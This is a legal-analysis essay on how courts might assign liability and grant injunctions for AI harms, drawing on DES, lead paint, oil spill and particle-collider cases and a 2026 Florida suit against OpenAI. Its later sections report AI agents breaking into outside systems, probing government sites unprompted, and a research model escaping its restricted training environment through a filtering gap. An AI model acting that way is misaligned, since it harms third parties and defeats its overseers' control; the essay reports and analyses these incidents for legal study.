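A person with a large loss can still have no case if several companies sell the same product and nobody can tell which of them sold the one that caused the injury. Judith Sindell was in this position. She alleged that she had developed a malignant tumour because her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Cancers linked to DES took at least 10 or 12 years to appear in the daughters of women who had used it. About 200 companies had made the drug from an identical formula, and by the time they fell ill, many daughters could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills.

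In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered its earlier ruling on two hunters who had carelessly fired towards the same man. It had held both liable because nobody could tell whose shot hit him. The judges thought it unfair to apply that rule to five of the 200 companies that made DES, since quite possibly none of the five had made the pills that hurt the claimant. They based liability on sales instead. A claimant must sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each then pays a percentage of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills that hurt her. One company had already been dismissed from the case after showing that it had not made DES until after Sindell was born.

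This works out fairly over many cases. A company that sold 20 per cent of the pills probably caused about 20 of every 100 injuries. If the damages for each injury are $1 million, the company ought to pay $20 million, which it does by paying $200,000 in each of the 100 cases. Frank Richardson, dissenting, objected that in any single case a company might have to pay a claimant it had very probably not harmed. He was right, but without this rule, companies that had certainly injured someone would have paid nothing.

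Courts have kept the rule narrow. California's highest court later decided that one maker's 10 per cent of sales was not a substantial share. In *Mullen v. Armstrong World Industries, Inc* (1988), a California appeal court refused to apply the rule to asbestos products, which vary in how dangerous they are.

AI models also vary in how often they cause harm. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to run a scam, and the victim can show only that it was one of two models. Each has half the market, but model A helps fraudsters once in every million requests and model B nine times. If damages follow market share, A's developer causes 10 per cent of the harm and pays 50 per cent of the damages. It also has too little reason to improve, because it pays for half of all the harm, whichever model causes it. If it prevents $1 million of fraud, it saves only $500,000, and its competitor saves the rest. With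 ten developers of equal size, each would keep a tenth of the benefit of its own precautions. This problem didn't arise in the same way with DES, because no manufacturer could make its pills safer without changing the formula.

A court could adjust the shares for risk by testing how often each model helps with fraud. In the example, this would correctly assign 10 per cent to A and 90 per cent to B. But the tests would have to resemble what fraudsters do, and the court would need usage figures, which nobody has for a model that people download and run privately.

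Market-share liability could still do some good, because a defendant can escape it by proving that its product wasn't involved. The drug companies had no records of who took their pills, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can log requests and might be able to use the log to clear itself. A developer that lets people download its model would not have this defence. Ramakrishnan worried that ordinary liability favours downloadable models because victims can't trace them. Market-share liability would instead favour models run on the developer's own servers.

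Sometimes a claimant can avoid the question of shares by suing further up the supply chain. If hundreds of apps run on one company's model and the fault lies in the model, it may not matter which app the victim used. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) argues that the model's developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component.

Tran looks at pooled compensation funds, such as those for people injured by vaccines. A fund can pay a victim without anyone having to decide which company was to blame. But a careful developer and a careless one contribute the same amount unless the fund has a way to tell them apart. Tran also doubts that governments racing each other to build AI would agree on a fund for harm that crosses borders, and questions whether taxpayers should underwrite a private technology as they do vaccines.

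### Public nuisance: the lead paint and opioid cases

A state or city can sue to end a public nuisance even if no resident has a claim worth bringing. If it wins, the defendant usually has to stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up, so the bill depends on the work required rather than on what each victim lost.

Ten Californian cities and counties used this approach against companies that had sold lead paint. The trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to make homes safe. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), the California Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment. The fund was meant to protect children from future harm by replacing windows and doors, stabilising old paint and dealing with contaminated soil. It offered nothing for the permanent damage lead had already done to children's brains.

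The companies objected that nobody had shown whose paint was in which house. The judges replied that this didn't matter, because the companies were liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Sherwin-Williams's own magazine had called white lead a "deadly cumulative poison" in 1900. In 1929 NL published a children's painting book in which a cartoon boy recommended lead paint for the playroom. Each company was liable for the whole cost, because none had shown how to divide it. But the judges found no evidence that the companies had promoted the paint for interiors after 1950, so they excluded newer homes and sent the case back for the fund to be reduced.

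California's highest court refused to hear the companies' appeal, as Neltner (2017) noted in *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals*. The trial judge reduced the fund to about $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, 19 years after the litigation began. According to Mondaq's *CA Appellate Court Upholds Most Significant Portions of $1.15B Abatement Judgment*, appeal courts everywhere else that had considered the issue had ruled the opposite way from California's.

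Oklahoma brought a similar claim against the drug company Johnson & Johnson, which it accused of misleading doctors and patients about the risks of opioid painkillers. In 2019 a trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million towards treatment and prevention, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in November 2021. Both states define a public nuisance in almost the same words, as something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, so the results differed because the judges read those words differently.

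The biggest disagreement was about what counts as a public right. The lead paint companies had argued that poisoning inside private houses was only a collection of private injuries. The California judges disagreed, comparing housing to water and electricity as something the whole community needs. Oklahoma's judges took the paint companies' view, reasoning that a lawful product that injures its users rarely violates a public right, however many people it injures.

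The Oklahoma judges also thought it important that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills once it had sold them, whereas in California it was enough that a company had helped to create the hazard. Nor did the Oklahoma judges accept that the payment would end the nuisance. Addiction would continue after the company had paid, and the money would go to government programmes that the company didn't run. Lead paint is easier to remove, because an inspector can find a contaminated window frame and a builder can replace it.

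Johnson & Johnson's victory didn't end the wider opioid litigation. The company and three large distributors agreed to pay up to $26 billion to settle claims by other states and local governments. Public nuisance claims can lead to large settlements even when their legal basis is doubtful, because a company facing thousands of suits may not want to risk losing some of them.

An attorney general who brings this claim over AI, as Florida's has against OpenAI, would have to answer all of these objections. Even California's rule has limits, because the judges distinguished the paint companies from gun makers in an earlier case, who had not promoted their products for a dangerous use. A developer that releases a model which criminals later misuse looks more like the gun makers. One that advertises a chatbot as a companion for lonely teenagers, while knowing from its own research that the chatbot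 harms them, looks much more like NL with its painting book.

### Charging for restoration

Environmental law goes further in separating the payment from the victims. In the United States, public officials can act as trustees for wildlife, water and public land and recover natural resource damages from whoever harms those resources. Fishermen and hotel owners can sue separately for their own losses.

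After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon agreed to pay the federal and state governments $900 million over ten years, largely to restore what the oil had damaged. Economists working for Alaska had instead measured the harm by asking households across the United States what they would pay to prevent another such spill. They arrived at $2.8 billion, although most of those households would never see the coast. Such surveys are controversial because respondents don't have to pay the amounts they name.

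The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 bases the payment mainly on repair. The polluter owes the cost of restoring or replacing the resources, the value the public loses in the meantime, and the cost of assessing the damage. Trustees can often calculate the loss without putting a price on nature. If oil stops 100 acres of marsh from functioning for ten years, the public loses 1,000 acre-years of marsh, which 50 new acres would replace in 20 years. The polluter then pays to create those 50 acres. Real calculations also allow for gradual recovery and give less weight to later years.

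The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an oil well leased by BP blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, produced the largest payment of this kind. BP agreed to pay up to $8.8 billion for natural resources, within a settlement of about $20.8 billion that a judge approved in 2016. Up to $700 million of the $8.8 billion was for damage that nobody yet knew about and for adjusting the restoration work. Exxon's settlement also allowed for unknown damage, through a clause worth up to $100 million. The governments asked for $92 million under it in 2006, because oil was still lying under some beaches, but Exxon didn't pay, and they dropped the claim in 2015.

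### Agent break-ins, and harm with nothing to restore

Class actions would do little for most victims of OpenAI's escaped agents. If 50 of the outside parties it notified had each spent $2,000 on cleanup, their claims would total $100,000, less than a class action would cost to run. Their losses also differ, since one might have deleted unwanted posts while another had to find out what an intruder had read. A company that spent money on either has a concrete injury, but one that only learned that an agent could have got in probably doesn't.

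Market-share liability, which would charge every developer according to its sales, isn't needed here because OpenAI admitted that the agent had run on its models. It wouldn't have helped much during the five days when Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agent it was, and it would have charged companies that had nothing to do with OpenAI's test. A duty to disclose incidents would be far more useful for identifying an intruder.

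Public nuisance fits better in some ways. OpenAI was running the agent itself, so it couldn't argue, as Johnson & Johnson did, that it had sold a product and lost control of it. A court could also order OpenAI to end the nuisance, for example by finding the remaining intrusions and paying to close them. But dozens of break-ins at private companies look like separate private injuries. The argument for a public right would be much stronger if agents had got into thousands of systems, or into a service that a whole city depended on.

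Natural resource damages don't apply, because no statute makes anybody a trustee for the internet. But the way they are measured would suit much of this harm, because Hugging Face knew what its systems were like before the break-in and could restore nearly everything except the secrecy of the exposed datasets.

Other harms attributed to AI have no identifiable earlier state to restore. The oil spill rules aim to return a resource to the condition it would have been in without the spill, which biologists in Alaska could estimate by comparing oiled beaches with clean ones nearby. If people gradually stop believing genuine recordings because convincing fakes are everywhere, the damage has no clear start date, and there is no comparable public that the fakes never reached. Politicians and older media have also affected people's trust. A child who has talked to a chatbot every day since learning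 to speak has no earlier personality to return to, and nobody can say what the child would otherwise have been like.

A court could order the company to pay for something useful, such as tools for checking recordings or counselling for children. But the court would have no natural way to decide how much was enough, and judges who agreed with Oklahoma's would say the company was funding public services rather than repairing any damage.

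## Injunctions against harm that has not yet happened

Preventing harm spares a judge from measuring the loss afterwards, but the judge must instead predict whether the harm will happen, usually after hearing experts who disagree. An unnecessary order also does harm.

### The tests for an injunction

American federal courts use one test for injunctions after a trial and a similar one while a case is pending. The first comes from *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006), in which a jury found that eBay had infringed a patent on a way of selling goods online. The Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's view that an injunction should follow almost automatically. It held that even a claimant who has won must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury, that damages would not make up for that injury, that an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side, and that the injunction would not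 harm the public interest. Although the first requirement refers to an injury already suffered, judges also grant injunctions against threatened injuries.

Justice Kennedy added that some firms own patents only to collect fees, and can use the threat of an injunction to charge far more than the invention is worth. Judge Bergan had the same worry about the neighbours of the cement plant. Kennedy thought damages might be enough for these patent owners.

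The test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Conservation groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, home to at least 37 species of marine mammals. The Navy had trained there for 40 years without a documented sonar injury, but in its own assessment it predicted that the training would cause hundreds of injuries and disturb the animals' behaviour about 170,000 times. A trial judge ordered the Navy to turn the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

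The Supreme Court threw out that restriction. It held that claimants must show that they are likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, which the justices thought too lenient. The justices didn't say how probable harm must be to count as "likely". They also held that the Navy's need to train against enemy submarines would outweigh the harm to the animals even if the claimants had proved that harm.

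One remark in *Winter* may help people who want to stop an untested technology. The justices thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". They were discussing a law that requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before acting, so a claimant without such a law could not rely heavily on the remark.

Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that courts had long used a sliding scale, sometimes accepting a lower likelihood of harm when the claimant was very likely to win. She did not believe that the majority had abolished it. Brown and Fazio likewise argue that the majority never dealt directly with the sliding scale. The federal appeals court for the western states has since kept part of it. A claimant there can get an injunction with a less certain legal case if the balance of hardships tips sharply in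 its favour, but it must still show that irreparable harm is likely. The remaining scale therefore does little for a claimant trying to prevent an improbable disaster. In a 2024 case between Starbucks and a federal labour official, the Supreme Court held that government agencies must also meet the test for an injunction unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

### How often courts grant injunctions

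Douglas Laycock, a leading scholar of remedies, doubted that the irreparable injury rule decided many cases. *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1990) examined more than 1,400 cases and found that courts almost never refused a final injunction simply because damages were adequate. If a claimant wanted an order instead of money, judges could nearly always find a reason why money was inadequate. When they refused an injunction, they had other reasons, such as hardship to the defendant or a threat to free speech, and cited the rule as a convenient explanation. Laycock thought the rule did matter before trial, where "irreparable injury" means harm that a court must address before it can hold a full hearing.

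*eBay* changed this for patents. Christopher Seaman's *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay* (2016) covers decisions from May 2006 to the end of 2013 and finds that trial courts granted about 73 per cent of contested requests. Firms that existed mainly to enforce patents succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for everyone else. Judges seem to have followed Kennedy's advice and asked whether the claimant wanted anything other than money.

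That should help a claimant who fears that an AI model will kill people, because a fee clearly would not solve the problem. But a patent owner who asks for a final injunction has already proved infringement, and the infringer is usually still selling the product. Seaman's 73 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what a court would do about an accident that has never happened.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

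Consider again the developer whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Suppose a claimant asks a court to delay the release for six months so that outside experts can test the model. The delay would cost the developer $200 million, and the tests would remove the danger. In a second case, the same delay would remove a 60 per cent chance of the model ruining an irreplaceable scientific archive worth $50 million.

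| Threat | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Is the harm likely? | Is the expected loss more than $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruined archive | 60% | $50 million | $30 million | Yes | No |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $10 trillion | $1 billion | No | Yes |

Under *Winter*, the catastrophe claim fails the requirement of likely harm, so the judge never weighs the hardships. The archive claim meets that requirement but would probably fail when the judge weighed the hardships. A court that compared only expected harms would delay the release to prevent the catastrophe, but not for the sake of the archive.

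A court that examined each AI release separately could find harm unlikely every time, even when the combined risk was high. If developers made 10,000 releases, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent.

Richard Posner, a federal judge and economist of law, put the expected-cost approach into a formula in a 1986 dispute over a distribution contract. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

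P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the claimant will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the claimant if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. When the harm itself is uncertain, Hp has to be the expected harm. Suppose that the claimant in the catastrophe case has only a 30 per cent chance of winning. The left side is 30 per cent of $1 billion, or $300 million, and the right side is 70 per cent of $200 million, or $140 million. The formula favours the injunction, although the claimant would fail two of *Winter*'s requirements.

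There is some precedent for weighing the size of a disaster in this way. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) discusses a Kentucky dispute from the 1940s between a railway and a coal company. The company was removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, and the railway feared a landslide. The trial judge refused an injunction because a slide would kill people only if a train was passing at the time. The appeals court reversed him in 1946. It admitted that the odds were against a disaster, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

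No judge could apply those words literally, since running a railway is also a gamble with human life. Johnson finds the opposite worry in an 1892 case about blasting rock in New York City. The blasting had already damaged the claimant's property, but the judge refused to stop it, reasoning that banning blasting as inherently dangerous would end all public improvements.

Expected-harm tests have a similar weakness. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero produces an infinite expected loss, and a claimant could stop any project by describing a way it might conceivably destroy the world. A defendant could respond that stopping the project might also lead to extinction. According to Johnson, Stephen Hawking said that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was vital to humanity's survival. A court that accepted tiny chances of extinction from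 both sides would have an infinite expected loss on each side of the formula and no way to choose between them.

Putting a finite value on extinction does not make a cost-benefit analysis reliable, because small changes to the guesses can reverse the result. Posner estimated the costs and benefits of an earlier collider on Long Island. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, discounted to about $500 trillion because the loss lay in the future, and assumed a 1 in 1 million chance of it over ten years. The expected loss was therefore $500 million. He put the research benefits at $2.1 billion and the construction and running costs at $1.7 billion, which left a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of the guesses slightly, raising the benefits to $3 billion and lowering the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. With the $5 million that economists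 more often used for a life, the loss from killing everyone then alive would be $30 quadrillion, and a 1 in 1 million chance of it would add an expected cost of $30 billion.

The result in the AI example also depends on the estimated probability. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the left side of the formula would fall from $300 million to $3 million and the court would refuse the injunction. Well-informed people's estimates of AI risk differ by more than that factor of 100. But a likelihood requirement that ignores the magnitude of the harm also relies on an estimate. It treats every chance below the threshold as zero, which is usually a worse estimate.

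### Reserve Mining: danger without proof of harm

Courts have ordered companies to remove a danger even when nobody could show that harm was likely. From 1955 the Reserve Mining Company processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and washed about 67,000 tons of waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied water to Duluth and other towns. In 1973 the federal government and its allies argued that the waste contained fibres like asbestos. Workers who inhaled asbestos had higher rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it could also cause cancer.

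In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), the trial judge heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days and closed the company's plant on 20 April 1974. He conceded that nobody could yet measure the danger, since asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to appear. But he thought the company could afford to dump its waste on land and was refusing to do so to protect its profits. The appeals court suspended his order two days later.

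In its final decision in *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the Eighth Circuit acknowledged that it couldn't call harm more likely than not. It still found the risk serious enough to justify an order, and the company's discharges had also broken federal and state pollution laws. Because the danger was not imminent, the court gave the company a reasonable time to move its dumping onto land or close. The judges thought the dust in the air was more dangerous than the fibres in the water, so they told the company to start reducing the dust immediately.

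The economic stakes partly explain the delay. The plant produced 12 per cent of the country's iron ore, according to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*, and the company proposed to spend about $243 million on a new disposal site. If Minnesota and the company could not agree on a site, the company would have a year to shut down, according to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Reserve Mining Company*. They did not agree, and in October 1976 the appeals court upheld a deadline of 7 July 1977, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976). The court also upheld fines on the company in that ruling, but only because the waste had discoloured the water. Reasonable medical concern was enough to justify an order about the future, but it did not prove that the company had broken its permit.

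The dispute over the site, called Mile Post 7, then moved to the state courts. In *Reserve Mining Co. v. Herbst* (1977), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on permits for the site a day after hearing the arguments. The company did not stop dumping in the lake until 1980, and the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company* describes appeals that also lasted until that year. At 67,000 tons a day, each extra year put about 24 million tons into the lake.

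Giving the company time made sense because the risk built up gradually, and another year of drinking the water probably added only a little to anyone's danger. It would make much less sense for an AI model that might cause a catastrophe on the day it was released. A court could instead order the developer to keep the model off the market until it had passed certain tests. The developer would still have a way to proceed, as the company did, but the public wouldn't bear the risk in the meantime.

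### When a statute has already weighed the harm

Claimants have also stopped projects by relying on laws that don't require the judge to weigh the harm, or that require officials to study it first. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against completing the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which the federal government had nearly finished at a cost of more than $100 million. The dam would flood a stretch of river where biologists had discovered a small fish, the snail darter. The Endangered Species Act barred federal agencies from destroying the habitat of an endangered species, and the Court held by six votes to three that judges therefore could not weigh the fish against the dam.

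Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could grant exemptions from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused one for Tellico, largely because even the remaining work was not worth its cost. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway in a spending bill, and the government closed the gates in November. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some fish to other rivers, and more were later found elsewhere. The injunction gave the biologists time to move the fish, although Congress overrode it in little more than a year.

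The harm at Tellico was close to certain when the Court ruled, as everyone expected flooding to destroy the only known population of snail darters. *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) concerned a danger much harder to predict. Scientists at the University of California wanted to spray potato plants with bacteria genetically modified to reduce frost damage. The National Institutes of Health, a federal research agency, had approved the experiment, which would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism. Critics feared that the bacteria might spread and disrupt ecosystems or even rainfall.

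A trial judge blocked the planned field test of the bacteria in May 1984, and the federal appeals court in Washington largely agreed the following February. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, and the agency that approved the test had not seriously considered what would happen if the bacteria spread. The judges ruled on that basis, without finding that the bacteria were dangerous. The appeals court stopped the test until the agency had considered the risk of spread, but removed a wider ban on approving similar releases. The scientists ran the test in 1987.

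The National Environmental Policy Act is a more promising model for uncertain technology, because a claimant has to prove only that nobody investigated the danger properly. Its record also partly answers the worry about frivolous claims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that claimants had filed fewer than 100 suits under the Act in 2011 and that the government won most of this litigation. But the Act applies only to federal actions, so it could not delay the release of a private company's AI model unless a federal agency had a substantial part in the release.

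The Supreme Court has since made it harder to use the Act to stop an activity. In a 2010 case about genetically modified alfalfa, it held that claimants who prove an environmental review was inadequate must still pass the full *eBay* test to get an injunction. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, it told judges to defer substantially to an agency's decision about what to study.

### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

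In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting up. They alleged that its collisions might turn the Earth into strange matter, create a black hole that swallowed the planet, or start a runaway reaction through a particle called a magnetic monopole. They sued CERN, the European organisation that built the collider, and the American agencies that helped pay for it. They relied on the same environmental act as the opponents of the bacteria.

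The trial judge treated the dispute over CERN's collider respectfully but dismissed the suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) found that the federal agencies' part in the project was too small to require an American environmental study. They had contributed $531 million, less than 10 per cent of the construction cost, and offered evidence that they had no say in how CERN ran the collider. The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal on broader grounds. It held that Wagner had no right to sue because he had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat. It also found that CERN had never received proper notice of the suit, so an order would not have affected the collider.

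To have standing to sue, a claimant must face a credible threat, so a case about a remote catastrophe can end before the court applies *Winter*. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting chemical because two to four of the group's roughly half a million members could expect to get skin cancer as a result. But in 2009, in a dispute over forest management, the Supreme Court refused to let groups sue merely because some member would probably suffer harm. Mank (2010), in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, expected that ruling to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more liberal than the court in Washington about claims over official procedure. He had argued earlier that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test.

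Counting expected victims works badly for catastrophes. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths gives each of the world's 8 billion people about a 1 in 80 million chance of dying. A group with half a million members would have an expected loss of about 0.006 members, so it couldn't sue under the 2006 reasoning. If the event would kill everyone instead, the expected loss would be 50 members and the group would have a much better claim.

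Johnson wanted courts to hear such cases on their merits. He accepted that judges can't check particle physics for themselves, and that nearly every physicist who could help them had a career at stake. But he thought judges were well equipped to examine the people who made the safety assessment. They could ask how new and changeable the underlying theory was, whether the work might contain ordinary mistakes, whether the group discouraged dissent, and whether its members had something to gain.

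The changing arguments for the safety of CERN's collider worried Johnson. In 1999 physicists said colliders would not be powerful enough to make black holes, but by 2001 new theories suggested that this one might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, but other physicists questioned that too. Its 2008 argument relied partly on the survival of certain dense stars, which dangerous black holes would have destroyed. Everyone who wrote the main papers behind that argument had a connection to CERN. Johnson also reported that four physicists who assessed an earlier collider had called a 1 in 5,000 risk of destroying the Earth "comfortable".

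He also drew on the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who argued that an expert's estimate of a risk holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose the estimated chance of disaster is 1 in 1 billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake, and such a mistake would raise the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, or 100 times the estimate. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

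Johnson's approach gives judges a good reason to distrust a safety assurance, but no way to determine whether the danger exists. Experts with a stake in a project may still be right, and most projects at the edge of science involve new theories and insiders who want to proceed. Johnson thought the chance of disaster was very slim and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. It has since run for years and found the Higgs boson, which it was built partly to look for. But as he had pointed out, years without an accident don't prove that the collider will stay safe.

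His method might work better for AI, where some insiders have spoken against their own interests. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A judge checking for bias would find it hard to dismiss a warning from people who make money by building the technology.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) gave a clearer rule when a German woman living in Zurich asked it to make her government act against the collider. It held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause an apocalypse, the danger must be practically ruled out according to current science. If scientists still discuss a coherent possibility of such a disaster, the state must take precautions and end its own participation in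 the project.

The woman still lost. The judges found her "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about" (translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world*, 2010). Critics of the collider had mostly argued that nobody had disproved their theories. The court would not make the state disprove every warning, because that would make large experiments impossible. It also left the assessment of disputed science largely to the government, which had considered the evidence and judged the collider safe.

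This rule deals with both halves of the problem better than *Winter* does. A claimant can succeed by showing a small probability of harm if the harm would be great enough, but must explain step by step how it would happen. The rule's weakness is that it requires trust in the government, which in this case was a member of CERN and helped to fund it. A government that wants its own companies to lead in AI would have a similar conflict of interest.

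### Whom an injunction binds and protects

American judges have occasionally given more weight to the size of a possible harm than to its likelihood. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and Judge Robert Warren had to apply the very strict rule against stopping publication in advance. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war, which would deprive its victims of free speech as well as life. He granted a preliminary injunction.

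The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from the computer programmer Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case almost immediately, and the magazine published the article. Warren's order didn't bind the newspaper, because a federal injunction binds only the parties, their employees and agents, and people who knowingly act with them. An order against one AI developer likewise doesn't stop its competitors or strangers who have already downloaded the model.

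A more recent ruling limits whom an injunction can protect. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, and three trial judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal courts probably lack the power to grant such universal injunctions. A judge may give complete relief to the people who sued, but may not go further to protect everyone else.

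Some court orders inevitably help people who did not sue. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, gave the example of a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The only practical remedy is to order the neighbour to turn it down, which also helps everyone else on the street. An order delaying the release of an AI model that could help cause a pandemic would be similar, because a court could not protect one claimant without protecting everyone else.

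A chatbot company can add safeguards to one account without changing others. If one teenager's parents won in federal court, the judge might therefore have no power to order protections for other children. The parents could seek to bring a class action for all affected families, which *CASA* still allows. They could also sue in state court, since the ruling concerned only federal judges' powers. A state attorney general may be best placed to seek a general order, because the state sues on behalf of the public.

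## Attempts to stop AI development by injunction

On 28 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Six weeks later, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to halt the most advanced work at five AI companies. Neither court is known to have ruled.

### What Florida asked for

Florida Attorney General Uthmeier had sued in Highlands County in June. His *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint's ten counts include unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida wants damages, the surrender of profits, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and an injunction.

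The September motion seeks a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. Its most ambitious request is the ban on developing models without outside guardrails. The other requests concern ChatGPT as a product. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida wants OpenAI to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT, stop collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and accuracy. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's humanlike manner, including its use of the first person, and wants OpenAI to stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

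Much of Florida's evidence consists of incidents that OpenAI itself has described. The state cites the break-in at Hugging Face, an attack on RubyGems (a service that distributes software to programmers), attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's entry into an Australian health statistics portal. It also cites a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had misbehaved. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) adds that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

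Some of the incidents on government websites were fairly mild. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one incident, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

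Florida also argues that the defendants have in effect endorsed the injunction, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a slowdown: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that safe development starts with what companies do themselves, and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

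The two sides had already fought over which court should hear the case. A defendant can move a state lawsuit to federal court if the suit depends on federal law, and Florida's relies partly on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. In mid-September a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the suit back to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Florida filed its motion two weeks later.

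The choice of court could affect the outcome. State judges don't have to follow *Winter*, which requires plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm is likely, or *CASA*, which limits injunctions that protect people outside the case.

### OpenAI's pause in training

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in late September, before Florida filed its motion, though reports differ on the order. Condon reported for the Associated Press on Saturday 26 September that OpenAI had announced the pause hours after disclosing on Friday that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. Florida filed the following Monday.

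The confusion seems to come from a November Reuters story. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the story as saying that an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters the company had paused training after Florida's filing. This is wrong if "filing" means the motion, though it would be true of the June lawsuit.

The motion therefore didn't cause the pause, unless OpenAI knew it was coming. The June lawsuit may have had some influence, since a company accused of recklessness has reason to look careful. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in its internet filtering and escaped a restricted training environment. OpenAI had also halted development in July, after the break-in at Hugging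 Face.

OpenAI can argue that an injunction is unnecessary because it has already paused the training. Florida can answer that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the decision to the company. American courts are generally wary of voluntary pauses, because the defendant could start again as soon as the case is over.

The pause also makes it harder for OpenAI to claim that an order would do it great damage. While OpenAI isn't training these models, having to satisfy an outside expert before restarting is a small burden. The burden would grow once OpenAI felt ready to resume and the expert disagreed.

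### Would Florida meet the test?

Florida's courts use a test much like the federal one and require the claimant to be substantially likely to win. The state has two advantages over a private claimant. Its consumer protection statute lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone likely to violate it. Florida appeal courts have also presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to enforce laws that protect the public.

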